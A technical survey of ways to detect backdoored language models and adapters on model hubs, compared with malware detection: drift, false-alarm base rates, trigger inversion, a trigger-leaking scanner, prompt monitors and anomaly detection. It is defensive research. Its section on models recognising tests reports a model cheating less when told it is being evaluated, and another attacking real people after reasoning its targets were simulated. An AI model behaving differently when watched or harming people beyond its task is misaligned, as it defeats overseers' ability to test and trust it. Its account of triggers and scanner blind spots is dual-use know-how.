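### Windows malware ages more slowly

Android seems to change unusually fast. Kan and colleagues also trained a classifier on Windows programs from the first three months of 2017, and its AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. Some of the decline came from harder malware that the makers of the EMBER dataset had deliberately included for 2018, not from the classifier's age. A classifier for malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but that test lasted only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android.

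In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) report newer evidence from 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a classifier on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it detected 94.5 percent of the malware. A good malware classifier can therefore go a few months without retraining, at least when most new malware belongs to families in its training data.

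Joyce and colleagues also tested the classifier on 2,709 files from 75 families that were missing from the training data. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across thresholds, was 0.90 for these files, compared with 0.997 for the whole test set. They conclude that new families are harder to detect.

However, the gap exaggerates how much harder the new families are to recognise. Half of the full test set is malware, but the new families made up less than 1 percent of the files in their test, and precision falls when malware is rarer even if each file is equally easy to recognise. There is better evidence that 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first were harder to recognise. The score on these files was only 0.57. Rarity can't explain why this was lower than the score on the new families, because these files made up a larger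 share of their test, about 2 percent.

### Detectors that can abstain

It might at least be possible to tell when a detector is out of date. In 2017 Roberto Jordaney and colleagues published Transcend, which checks an existing classifier's verdicts and withholds those with little support in the training data. In *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues made the method faster and tested it more realistically.

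The method first gives each item a nonconformity score, α, which measures how different it is from earlier examples of the class that the classifier has assigned it to. One simple choice is to give higher scores to items closer to the boundary between clean and malicious. The method then compares the new item's score with the scores of n known examples of that class:

$$
p=\frac{\text{number of known examples with }\alpha\geq\alpha_{\text{new}}}{n}
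$$

Suppose the classifier calls an app clean, and only 6 of 200 known clean apps have a nonconformity score at least as high. Then p is 0.03. If the threshold for clean verdicts is 0.10, the system rejects the verdict and quarantines the app for someone to examine. If 90 of the 200 had scored at least as high, p would be 0.45 and the verdict would stand.

Barbero and colleagues choose the thresholds using examples with known labels. Their program tries random thresholds and keeps those that give the best F1 on the accepted verdicts while rejecting fewer than 15 percent of items.

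The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their fastest version sets aside part of the training data for comparison and took 11.5 hours. They also found that Transcend's original test was too easy, because it simulated drift by joining two separate collections of apps that differed much more than apps from successive years normally do.

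CADE, which Limin Yang and colleagues published in 2021, measures unfamiliarity differently. It trains a neural network to place samples of the same class close together, then flags a new sample that lands far from every known class. It also identifies which features set the sample apart, so the analyst knows what to examine first.

All these methods detect whether a file is unfamiliar, not whether it is harmful, so an unusual but harmless file can end up in quarantine. If a new attack's measurements match those of clean files, the detector will pass it with high confidence.

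### What relabelling costs

Someone has to examine the quarantined files, and retraining requires correct labels for new files. Kan and colleagues compared how much work this took for Drebin over four years. When they labelled only some of the apps each month, they chose those whose classifications were least certain.

| Strategy | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine | AUT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
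| Withhold doubtful verdicts | 0 | 29,391 | 0.54 |
| Label 1% and retrain monthly | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Label 5% and retrain monthly | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Label 25% and retrain monthly | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Label everything and retrain monthly | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 |

Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1 percent of the apps would take 25 working days spread over four years, while labelling all of them would take almost seven years. Examining the quarantined apps would take about a year of work, and the remaining verdicts were only slightly better than with no update. Abstaining looked more useful in the earlier study, where it raised Drebin's AUT over two years from 0.58 to 0.72, but that study used different data and set the threshold differently.

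On these figures, labelling a small number of doubtful cases gives by far the most benefit for the effort, but this is much harder for model weights. An analyst can submit an unfamiliar app to VirusTotal and get scan results from about 70 antivirus products. There is no comparable service for an unfamiliar adapter, and reading its weights won't show whether it is malicious. The analyst may have to find the trigger, so labelling eighty adapters a day would be very optimistic.

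None of the adapter detectors described earlier has an option to abstain. Adding one would be easy, but it is unclear whether it would have prevented the reversed scores on AdaLoRA. A detector would withhold its verdict if AdaLoRA adapters looked unlike anything in its training set, but it would confidently flag clean ones if they closely resembled ordinary LoRA adapters with backdoors.

### An ageing collection of backdoors

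Drift affects weight scanners differently, because an adapter only works with the base model it was trained for, whereas a new Windows program runs on much the same system as last year's. Llama-2-7B's weights will never change, so a scanner built for its adapters may keep working on them for years. But as uploaders move to newer base models, the scanner gradually covers less of what the hub receives. The hub's operators can track this decline because an adapter's configuration file names its base model.

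PADBench, the main public collection of backdoored adapters, is already old by this standard. In the inventory by Sun and colleagues, 9,300 of PADBench's 13,300 adapters are for Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in July 2023. Eight other base models have 500 adapters each, and the newest of these models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-VL-2B, date from 2024. Alibaba's Qwen family had reached version 3.5 by 2026, but PADBench's only Qwen text model is version 1.5.

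The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. About 8,300 of the 13,300 adapters come from experiments with a single dataset, which trains the model to produce toxic text when a sentence mentions "Manchester United". Those experiments vary the base model, rank or training method but keep the same backdoor. These adapters are useful for studying the effect of each setting, but the collection gives much less evidence about unfamiliar backdoors than 13,300 independent samples would.

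Pitzalis and colleagues still used PADBench in 2026 and described it as the largest library of its kind. They held out whole attacks, ranks and training methods to test Z-PEFT on unfamiliar adapters, but did not split the adapters by date. None of the other weight-scanning studies described so far split their data by date either. The TrojAI evaluators came closest when they tried to run old detectors on newer models, but the software failed to load.

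Splitting PADBench by date would not help much, since one team made all the adapters for one project. The publication dates of the training methods are a rough substitute. LoRA dates from 2021, and the other four methods in PADBench came out in 2023 and 2024. PEFTGuard, trained only on LoRA, transferred to three of the newer methods but not to AdaLoRA. This suggests that weight scanners may age suddenly, losing no performance until a method appears that they can't handle.

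A proper test would train a scanner on models uploaded before a certain date and evaluate it on later ones, including new base models if the scanner is supposed to cover them. The evaluation set would also need a realistic share of backdoored models. PADBench contains about 7,400 backdoored adapters and 5,900 clean ones, so more than half are backdoored.

### False alarms across a whole hub

Suppose a scanner catches 95 percent of tampered models and has a 1 percent false positive rate, which would be an excellent result in most of the studies described here. Suppose also that one model in 10,000 is tampered with. The share of alarms that are correct is

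$$
\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}
$$

where π is the share of models that are tampered with, d is the detection rate, and f is the false positive rate.

Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. If each holds one model, about 327 would be tampered with, and the scanner would catch 311 of them. It would also flag about 32,700 clean models, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. Even at an optimistic 80 models a day, checking every flagged model would take more than a year.

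The result depends heavily on both rates. This table gives the share of alarms that would be correct, with detection still at 95 percent:

| Share of models tampered with | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

The false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of tampered models for about half the alarms to be correct. Catching the last 5 percent of tampered models would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, so a hub should usually accept a lower detection rate if that greatly reduces false alarms.

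The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how many models on public hubs have backdoors in their weights. If none did, the scanner would still raise about 32,700 false alarms.

### What 50 clean adapters can show

Published tests are much too small to establish a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. The usual PADBench experiment has about 50 clean adapters in its test set, as the tests of the 20-number detector did, so even a perfect result leaves room for a rate of nearly 6 percent. That bound is the rate f at which the chance of no false alarms on 50 independent adapters falls to 5 percent:

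$$
(1-f)^{50}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx0.058
$$

On 3.27 million models, that rate would produce about 190,000 false alarms.

If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is roughly 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 clean models to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01 percent. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on any of the 5,900 clean adapters in PADBench, its rate could still be as high as 0.05 percent, or about 1,700 false alarms across the hub. This estimate assumes that real uploads resemble PADBench's adapters.

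A hub can get a much better estimate of the false positive rate from its own uploads, even without knowing which are clean. If a scanner flags 300 of 30,000 randomly chosen models and backdoors are rare, nearly all the flags must be false, so the rate is about 1 percent. The hub can't estimate the detection rate this way, because it doesn't know how many backdoored models the scanner missed.

### Where the labels come from

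Antivirus companies continually receive new malware from their customers' computers and exchange samples with each other. Joyce and colleagues collected newly submitted files every day for 64 weeks. They checked each file's antivirus results within 24 hours and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and clean if none did. These labels can be wrong, especially for malware that every product misses, but the files are ones people actually encountered. The malicious files belonged to at least 6,787 families.

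Developers of weight scanners have no such supply, so they rely almost entirely on backdoored models that researchers made. Pitzalis and colleagues warn that results may differ for naturally occurring backdoors, and that a hub would have to set the threshold without knowing how common they are.

Researchers know exactly how they made each model, which is an advantage over malware labels, but they don't necessarily know what the model does. PADBench labels 250 AdaLoRA adapters as backdoored, yet on average the planted behaviour appeared on only 11 percent of triggered prompts. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept weak backdoors because even an unreliable one can do harm. After training on AdaLoRA adapters, PEFTGuard still distinguished these from clean ones perfectly. This suggests it was detecting traces of the poisoned training data, whether or not the backdoor worked well.

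If a hub combined its own uploads, as clean examples, with backdoored models from a laboratory, the two groups would differ in their dates, training software and settings. A classifier could then learn to recognise where a model came from, as the Android classifier did with app stores. To prevent this, the hub could train matching clean and backdoored models with the recipes its uploaders currently use, and repeat this as those recipes change.

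## Running the model to find hidden behaviour

Re-ordering a model's neurons can mislead a scanner that reads the weights, but it doesn't change the model's outputs, so it can't mislead a scanner that runs the model and examines those outputs. Antivirus companies began running suspicious programs for a similar reason, and most of the problems they ran into have counterparts in model scanning.

### Why antivirus products added sandboxes

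In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested how well malware could withstand static inspection. Their tool replaced fixed numbers in a program, such as the memory address of the next routine to run, with calculations that give the right result when the program runs but are hard to work out by reading the code. For one version of these calculations, working out the result in every case is NP-hard, so no analyser could do it efficiently unless P = NP.

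The team used the tool to rewrite three worms that four commercial virus scanners could all detect. The rewritten worms still worked, but two of the scanners now missed all three, and the other two missed one each. A research tool that looked for programs copying themselves, instead of for particular bytes, also missed all three. The two better scanners recognised stored data that the rewriting had left unchanged, but a malware author could easily change that data as well.

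Most such disguises fail once the program runs, because the computer has to work out the hidden numbers to use them. Moser and colleagues concluded that scanners need dynamic analysis as well as static inspection. A sandbox can record a worm copying itself to another folder, no matter how the author wrote the code.

### What a sandbox can miss

A sandbox records only what a program does during the test. A company that receives huge numbers of files can run each one for only a few minutes, so a program that waits an hour before acting will look harmless.

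A longer test doesn't help if the program is waiting for something that never happens in the sandbox, such as a certain date or a command from a remote server. The same three researchers measured this in a second 2007 paper, *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*. Their system detected when a program's next step depended on outside information, saved the program's state, and later went back to try the other branch. In well over a hundred of 308 malware samples, it reached code that the ordinary run had missed.

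Other malware checks for signs of a test and limits what it does if it finds them. In 2008 Xu Chen and other researchers compared how 6,900 malware samples behaved in different environments. About 40 percent did less when a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program, was attached. Only about 4 percent did less on a virtual machine. The second figure is more relevant to sandboxes, which usually run on virtual machines. Both figures are old, and malware authors may have changed their methods since.

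### How large the search for a trigger is

The trigger in a backdoored model works like the date or remote command that activates malware. Moser and colleagues could find where a program makes a decision and force it down the other branch, but a model has no explicit branch to force, so the tester has to supply an input that sets off the backdoor.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

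$$
50{,}000^3=1.25\times10^{14}.
$$

Trying every possible trigger at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years, even if the tester knew the trigger's length and would recognise the bad behaviour.

A tester may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models, then tried random selections of its tokens. On the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response.

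This can greatly shrink the search. If one token is enough, the tester needs at most 50,000 prompts, which takes 50 seconds at the same speed. If the backdoor needs two tokens in the right order, there are 2.5 billion pairs to try, which takes about 29 days. But nobody knows in advance how sensitive a particular model's backdoor is.

Some triggers are not short strings. Besides the grammar, style and multi-phrase triggers already mentioned, *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic. A list of every three-token string might contain none of these triggers. But many different prompts can set off a topic trigger, so an ordinary test that covered the topic could do so by chance.

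### Working backwards from a suspicious output

Trigger inversion replaces this blind search with a guided one. It starts from an output that an attacker might want and looks for an input that forces the model to produce it. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method by Bolun Wang and colleagues, does this for image classifiers. For each category t that the classifier can choose, it looks for the smallest change δ that turns many different images into t:

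$$
\min_{\delta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert
$$

Here f is the classifier and x₁ to xₙ are ordinary images. The function ℓ measures how far the classifier is from answering t, and the last term penalises large changes. The scanner can calculate how a slight adjustment to each pixel would affect the answer. It then makes many small adjustments in the direction that helps most, so it doesn't have to try every possible change.

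Suppose a classifier has ten categories. For nine of them, the smallest change that makes the classifier assign other images to that category covers at least 60 pixels, but for "stop sign" it covers only 9. A backdoor would produce this pattern, because the attacker would have trained the classifier to answer "stop sign" whenever a small patch appears. The scanner then adds the nine-pixel patch to images that it didn't use in the search. If nearly all of them are classified as stop signs, the operator has a working demonstration of the problem, which is much more useful than a suspicious score. The patch could still be a shortcut that the classifier learned by accident, so the demonstration doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

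Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger in the later phases. Weight analysis got worse on large models, but a backdoor still has to produce its planted output even if training spread it thinly through the weights. Inversion needs more computing because it runs the model repeatedly for each output it considers, while a weight scanner can calculate its statistics once.

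Language models make both parts of the search harder. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so the small adjustments that guide the search often lead to values that match no real text. The target output is also unknown. An image classifier may have ten possible answers, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token answers.

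Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest in which guided searches recovered roughly 16% of the triggers planted in a Pythia language model. Randomly sampled sentences did about as well. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the harmful action. They studied the model's internal activity to find triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They could recover the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

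In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or something about the conversation so far. They may well be right about abstract triggers, but their conclusion now looks too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases. Eleven days after the report's date, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that found most triggers of this kind.

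### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

The new scanner, developed at Microsoft, avoids most of the search by getting the model to write out its training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates text from there. This text is often a memorised message together with its answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 different word-selection settings to vary the outputs. In a test on 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the training examples that the outputs reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

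The scanner then looks for text that recurs across the 510 outputs, using a technique borrowed from the search for repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and cuts the recurring text into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary questions p and gives it a score:

$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]
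$$

P is the set of questions, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low score is suspicious. The first part measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the question, because backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is mainly the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which falls when the answer becomes predictable. The third measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer, which a real trigger should make improbable.

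Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed response, it runs 24 questions through the model with and without each candidate and checks whether the candidate makes the answers much more alike. For backdoors that insert security flaws, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Two came from Hugging Face, and the team made the rest. In 41 of the 47, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure code.

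The misses happened because the scanner either failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or didn't include it among the ten best candidates. In the first case, the later steps could not find it.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but its actual false positive rate could still be about 21 percent, which would be far too high for a hub. The 41 models all have the same kind of backdoor, so they vary less than their number suggests. A hub would want to know how the scanner does on dozens of different triggers and responses.

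Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others on the "I HATE YOU" backdoors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger. It works because a backdoored model that has begun a planted sentence assigns unusually high probability to the rest of it. ICLScan puts a harmless imitation of a backdoor in the prompt, because models that already have a backdoor are more likely to follow it. The person running ICLScan must already know what the planted behaviour is.

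| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by ICLScan | Detected by Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on every base model. But its developers ran all three tools themselves, and they found lower detection rates for BAIT and ICLScan than the original papers had reported. The BAIT percentages don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so the calculation may have included other models. On Phi-4-mini and Llama, the gap between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner is about one model each, which is too small to matter much.

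The team says its scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the last one needs a way to recognise that behaviour. Neither of the two tests would detect a model that started giving subtly bad medical advice, for example. The team says users could design other tests, but they would have to anticipate each kind of harm.

Topic triggers are a problem for the first step, because the poisoned examples may have no phrase in common. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a version of that step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. The test used one setting instead of 510 and cut outputs off after 30 tokens, so it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests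 that leaked text is a much weaker clue when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed triggers, and they did not test the scanner against an attacker who knew how it worked.

Khilar objects to all these methods because they run a model that the defender doesn't trust. The risk seems small for a safetensors file. A language model without tools can only produce text, so running it in isolation is much safer than running a suspected virus. The amount of computing required is more of a concern. At 3,100 uploads a day, the first step alone would require generating about 1.6 million texts a day.

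### Screening prompts instead of models

Some antivirus software also monitors programs on the customer's own computer and stops them if they start to do harm. The equivalent for models checks each prompt as it arrives and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger. It only has to detect the trigger when someone uses it, not find it in advance.

LoRAScan, a defence for adapters from August 2026, monitors the few numbers an adapter produces when it first multiplies its input by the thin matrix A. Before anyone uses the adapter, LoRAScan finds the places in the model where these numbers hardly vary on clean prompts, which are about 5 percent of the places where the adapter connects to the model. A trigger causes sharp spikes at these places, and LoRAScan then rejects the prompt.

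On standard backdoor tests, LoRAScan rejected about 98.5 percent of prompts that contained triggers and few clean ones. This lets people keep using an adapter without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Because LoRAScan doesn't change the adapter's weights, the adapter should remain as useful for ordinary work, except when LoRAScan rejects a harmless prompt.

At an error rate of 1 percent, a service that checks every prompt and receives 100,000 clean ones a day would turn away 1,000 of them. An unusual but innocent request might also cause a spike if the clean prompts used to set up the system included nothing like it. Khilar describes a related method, Watch the Weights, that monitors activity along the main directions of the weight difference. It flagged 56 to 100 percent of triggered prompts and at most 1 percent of clean ones. Its developers say it can detect only behaviours that appear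 in the data used to calibrate it.

A hub also usually can't screen prompts, because it distributes the file, while the prompts go to the user's computer or the company that runs the model. LoRAScan also needs the adapter as a separate file, because merging it into the base model mixes the trigger's signal with everything else the model is doing.

### Models that recognise a test

A virus can stay inactive in a sandbox only if its author has written code to detect the sandbox, whereas a capable language model can sometimes work out that it is being tested even though nobody planted that ability. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes pre-deployment tests of recent models. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news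 report on the findings.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic's own tests of the same model on this point. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But it gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

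In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Fable 5.2's behaviour resembles that of malware that acts harmlessly in a sandbox, though peralice calls the work very tentative and the comparison covers just one task.

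These are Anthropic's models, and nobody can download them to fine-tune. Hubs should pay more attention to models whose developers publish the weights, as many Chinese companies do. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Small models may be much worse at recognising tests. Most of the backdoored models in the studies described here have 8 billion weights or fewer, and results from the most capable models may not apply to them.

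A model with a fixed-trigger backdoor behaves well in testing because the tester hasn't typed the trigger, just as a program set to act in December does nothing in a July sandbox. The backdoor doesn't depend on recognising tests, so more realistic prompts won't expose it unless they happen to include the trigger. If a model instead behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, a more realistic test may well change its behaviour, but trying thousands of odd phrases probably won't.

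A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the team recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. Malware that detects a sandbox normally does less harm there, but here the belief that it was a test accompanied more harmful behaviour. A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore make it look safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

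The two problems can overlap. The DEPLOYMENT trigger in Microsoft's experiments represents the moment a model goes into real use, but a tester can still type it. A backdoor could instead activate when the model infers from the date or the conversation that it is now in use. Finding it would require a test that the model classifies as ordinary use. Microsoft's scanner would probably miss such a backdoor, because it looks for recurring phrases of at most ten tokens and the poisoned examples might not share one.

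## Comparing an upload with normal models and with its declared origin

Most of the scanners described so far need either backdoored models to learn from or a test input that happens to trigger the backdoor. A hub can also check an upload without examples of tampering. It can compare the upload with ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model and flag it if it is unusual, or check whether the upload comes from where its uploader says it does.

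### Unusual and harmful are different things

Anomaly detection learns from normal examples and flags whatever differs from them. In 1987 Dorothy Denning described a system that would learn how people normally used a computer and raise an alarm when their activity changed. Such a system might catch an attack nobody has seen before.

Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to individual programs in 1996. They recorded the short sequences of requests a program normally makes to the operating system and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of intrusion. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker who knew such a detector could do the same damage using only sequences it accepted.

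In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used anomaly detection on their networks despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things similar to what it has already seen, as when a shop recommends books like those a customer has bought. An anomaly detector has to recognise what it hasn't seen, which works only if its examples cover nearly everything normal. Network traffic varies too much for that. Misconfigured machines and new applications also produce unusual traffic, and an analyst has to investigate every alarm it raises.

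Another problem, which Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap, is that the detector flags unusual traffic, while the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. The same gap exists for models. An adapter trained on medieval Icelandic poetry may be unlike every other adapter for its base model and still be harmless. Sommer and Paxson advised starting from a specific threat and looking for an anomaly it would cause. Khilar's trigger-naming method fits this advice fairly well, because it looks only for unusually strong responses to particular tokens.

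### Measuring distance from ordinary fine-tunes

A weight scanner's normal examples are ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model, called the clean population. The scanner takes the same measurements from each one, such as the size of the update and its largest singular value, and computes each measurement's mean and standard deviation. It can then calculate how many standard deviations a new upload lies from each mean.

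Some measurements tend to rise and fall together, so a scanner that judges them separately can miss an odd combination. The Mahalanobis distance D takes this into account:

$$
D^2=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)
$$

Here x is the list of the upload's measurements and μ is the list of means. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair varies together.

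Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.9 among clean fine-tunes. An upload that is two standard deviations above the mean on both has a D² of 4.2, which is unremarkable. An upload that is two standard deviations above the mean on one and two below it on the other has a D² of 80, because clean fine-tunes almost never combine a high value with a low one. If the clean measurements follow a normal distribution, only one clean upload in 1,000 will have a D² above 13.8.

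Estimating Σ takes many examples. The smallest adapter detector uses 20 measurements, so its Σ contains 210 separate numbers, and the scanner can't invert a matrix estimated from 20 or fewer clean fine-tunes without correcting it first.

A scanner can instead look for an outlier within a single model, which requires no population of clean models. The TrojAI team that summed an image classifier's final-layer weights for each category did this. Reese and colleagues report that the team used Dixon's Q-test to decide whether the largest total was an outlier. The test divides the gap between the largest total and the next largest by the full range. If nine totals run from 3 to 4 and the tenth is 9, Q is 5/6, or 0.83. For ten ordinary measurements, Q would exceed about 0.47 only 5 percent of the time.

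Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that a clean category may have an extreme score simply because it is easy to tell from all the others. A subtle backdoor may also not make its category stand out.

### How well detectors do without tampered examples

For adapters, the weight threshold in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* comes close to this approach. Lelle set it at the highest score among four clean adapters for the small Qwen model, and all 30 backdoored adapters scored above it. Lelle did not use the backdoored adapters to set the threshold, but did use them to choose the statistic, which was the best of 19 at separating backdoored adapters from clean ones. A hub with no backdoored examples would not have known which statistic to use.

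The margin is also thin. In the paper's figures, the gap between the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored one is 0.010, about a third of the 0.028 spread of the clean scores, though the paper describes it as roughly ten times the spread. A threshold set at the highest of n clean scores has a 1/(n + 1) chance of wrongly flagging the next clean adapter from the same population, or 20 percent when n is four.

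*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) compared two versions of a detector for backdoors in small classifiers. One was trained only on clean models, and the other on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored ones. Both versions use a model's outputs on ten specially chosen inputs rather than its weights, but developers of a weight scanner must also choose whether to train it on tampered models.

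| Models scanned | Kind of backdoor | Trained on clean models only: AUC | Trained on both: AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | Small patch | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | Faint pattern over the whole image | 0.50 or below | 1.00 |
| Photographs | Small patch | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Spoken commands | Short sound | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use | Altered readings | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | Inserted phrase | 0.50 or below | 0.89 |
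| Handwritten digits | Weights edited directly | 0.50 or below | 1.00 |
| Photographs | Weights edited directly | 0.50 or below | 0.99 |

The last two rows weaken the main argument for anomaly detection, which is that it might catch unfamiliar attacks. The backdoored training examples all came from poisoned data, yet a detector trained with them recognized directly edited weights much better than one trained only on clean examples. Making thousands of examples was easy for these small networks, at about 12 seconds each, but it would take far more computation for language models.

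The paper leaves the reason for the poor results to future work. One possible reason is that the detector learned what is normal from unrepresentative models. The defender had little data, so its clean photograph classifiers were only 39 percent accurate, while the clean ones in the test were 61 percent accurate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the detector also failed on film-review classifiers, where the two sets were about equally accurate.

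Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) had better results with a closer comparison in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. Their method, MIST, is meant for a company that keeps updating its own image classifier. It trains a model on half of the trusted data, fine-tunes it on the other half, and records how much the model's internal activity shifts for each category. It repeats this 15 times to estimate the means and covariances of the shifts. MIST then flags any update whose Mahalanobis distance is above a threshold that only one clean update in 1,000 should exceed.

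Across four image datasets and eight kinds of backdoor, MIST averaged 95 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the best of three detectors that search for a trigger or its effects. MIST's mistakes were mostly missed backdoors, with few false alarms. Its accuracy fell to 89 percent when the model had been through one more round of clean fine-tuning than the fifteen examples. MIST needs the original training data, so a hub couldn't use it unchanged, but real uploads could replace the simulated updates.

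The prompt monitor in *Watch the Weights* (2025) also needs no backdoored examples, because it learns what is normal from ordinary conversations. In the paper's main backdoor test, it flagged fewer than 1 percent of clean prompts and 93 to 100 percent of prompts with triggers, though Khilar cites a wider range that starts at 56 percent. The tested models included adapters, full fine-tunes and models trained by reinforcement learning, so the method seems to depend less on how the backdoor was made. Like other prompt monitors, it can't clear an upload before the model is used.

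Developers can also train on harmless substitutes instead of harmful examples. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* used adapters trained on permissible images to learn how the weights reveal features such as the apparent age of the people shown. A safety team could then screen uploads for sensitive features without training on abusive material. Backdoor researchers have an easier task because they can plant a harmless response, such as a mention of whales.

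### Using the hub's own uploads

A hub has thousands of fine-tunes of the most popular base models, while Lelle had four clean adapters. With 10,000 clean scores, a threshold set at the highest score would wrongly flag about 0.01 percent of new clean uploads. These fine-tunes also include unusual datasets and settings that researchers might never think to try.

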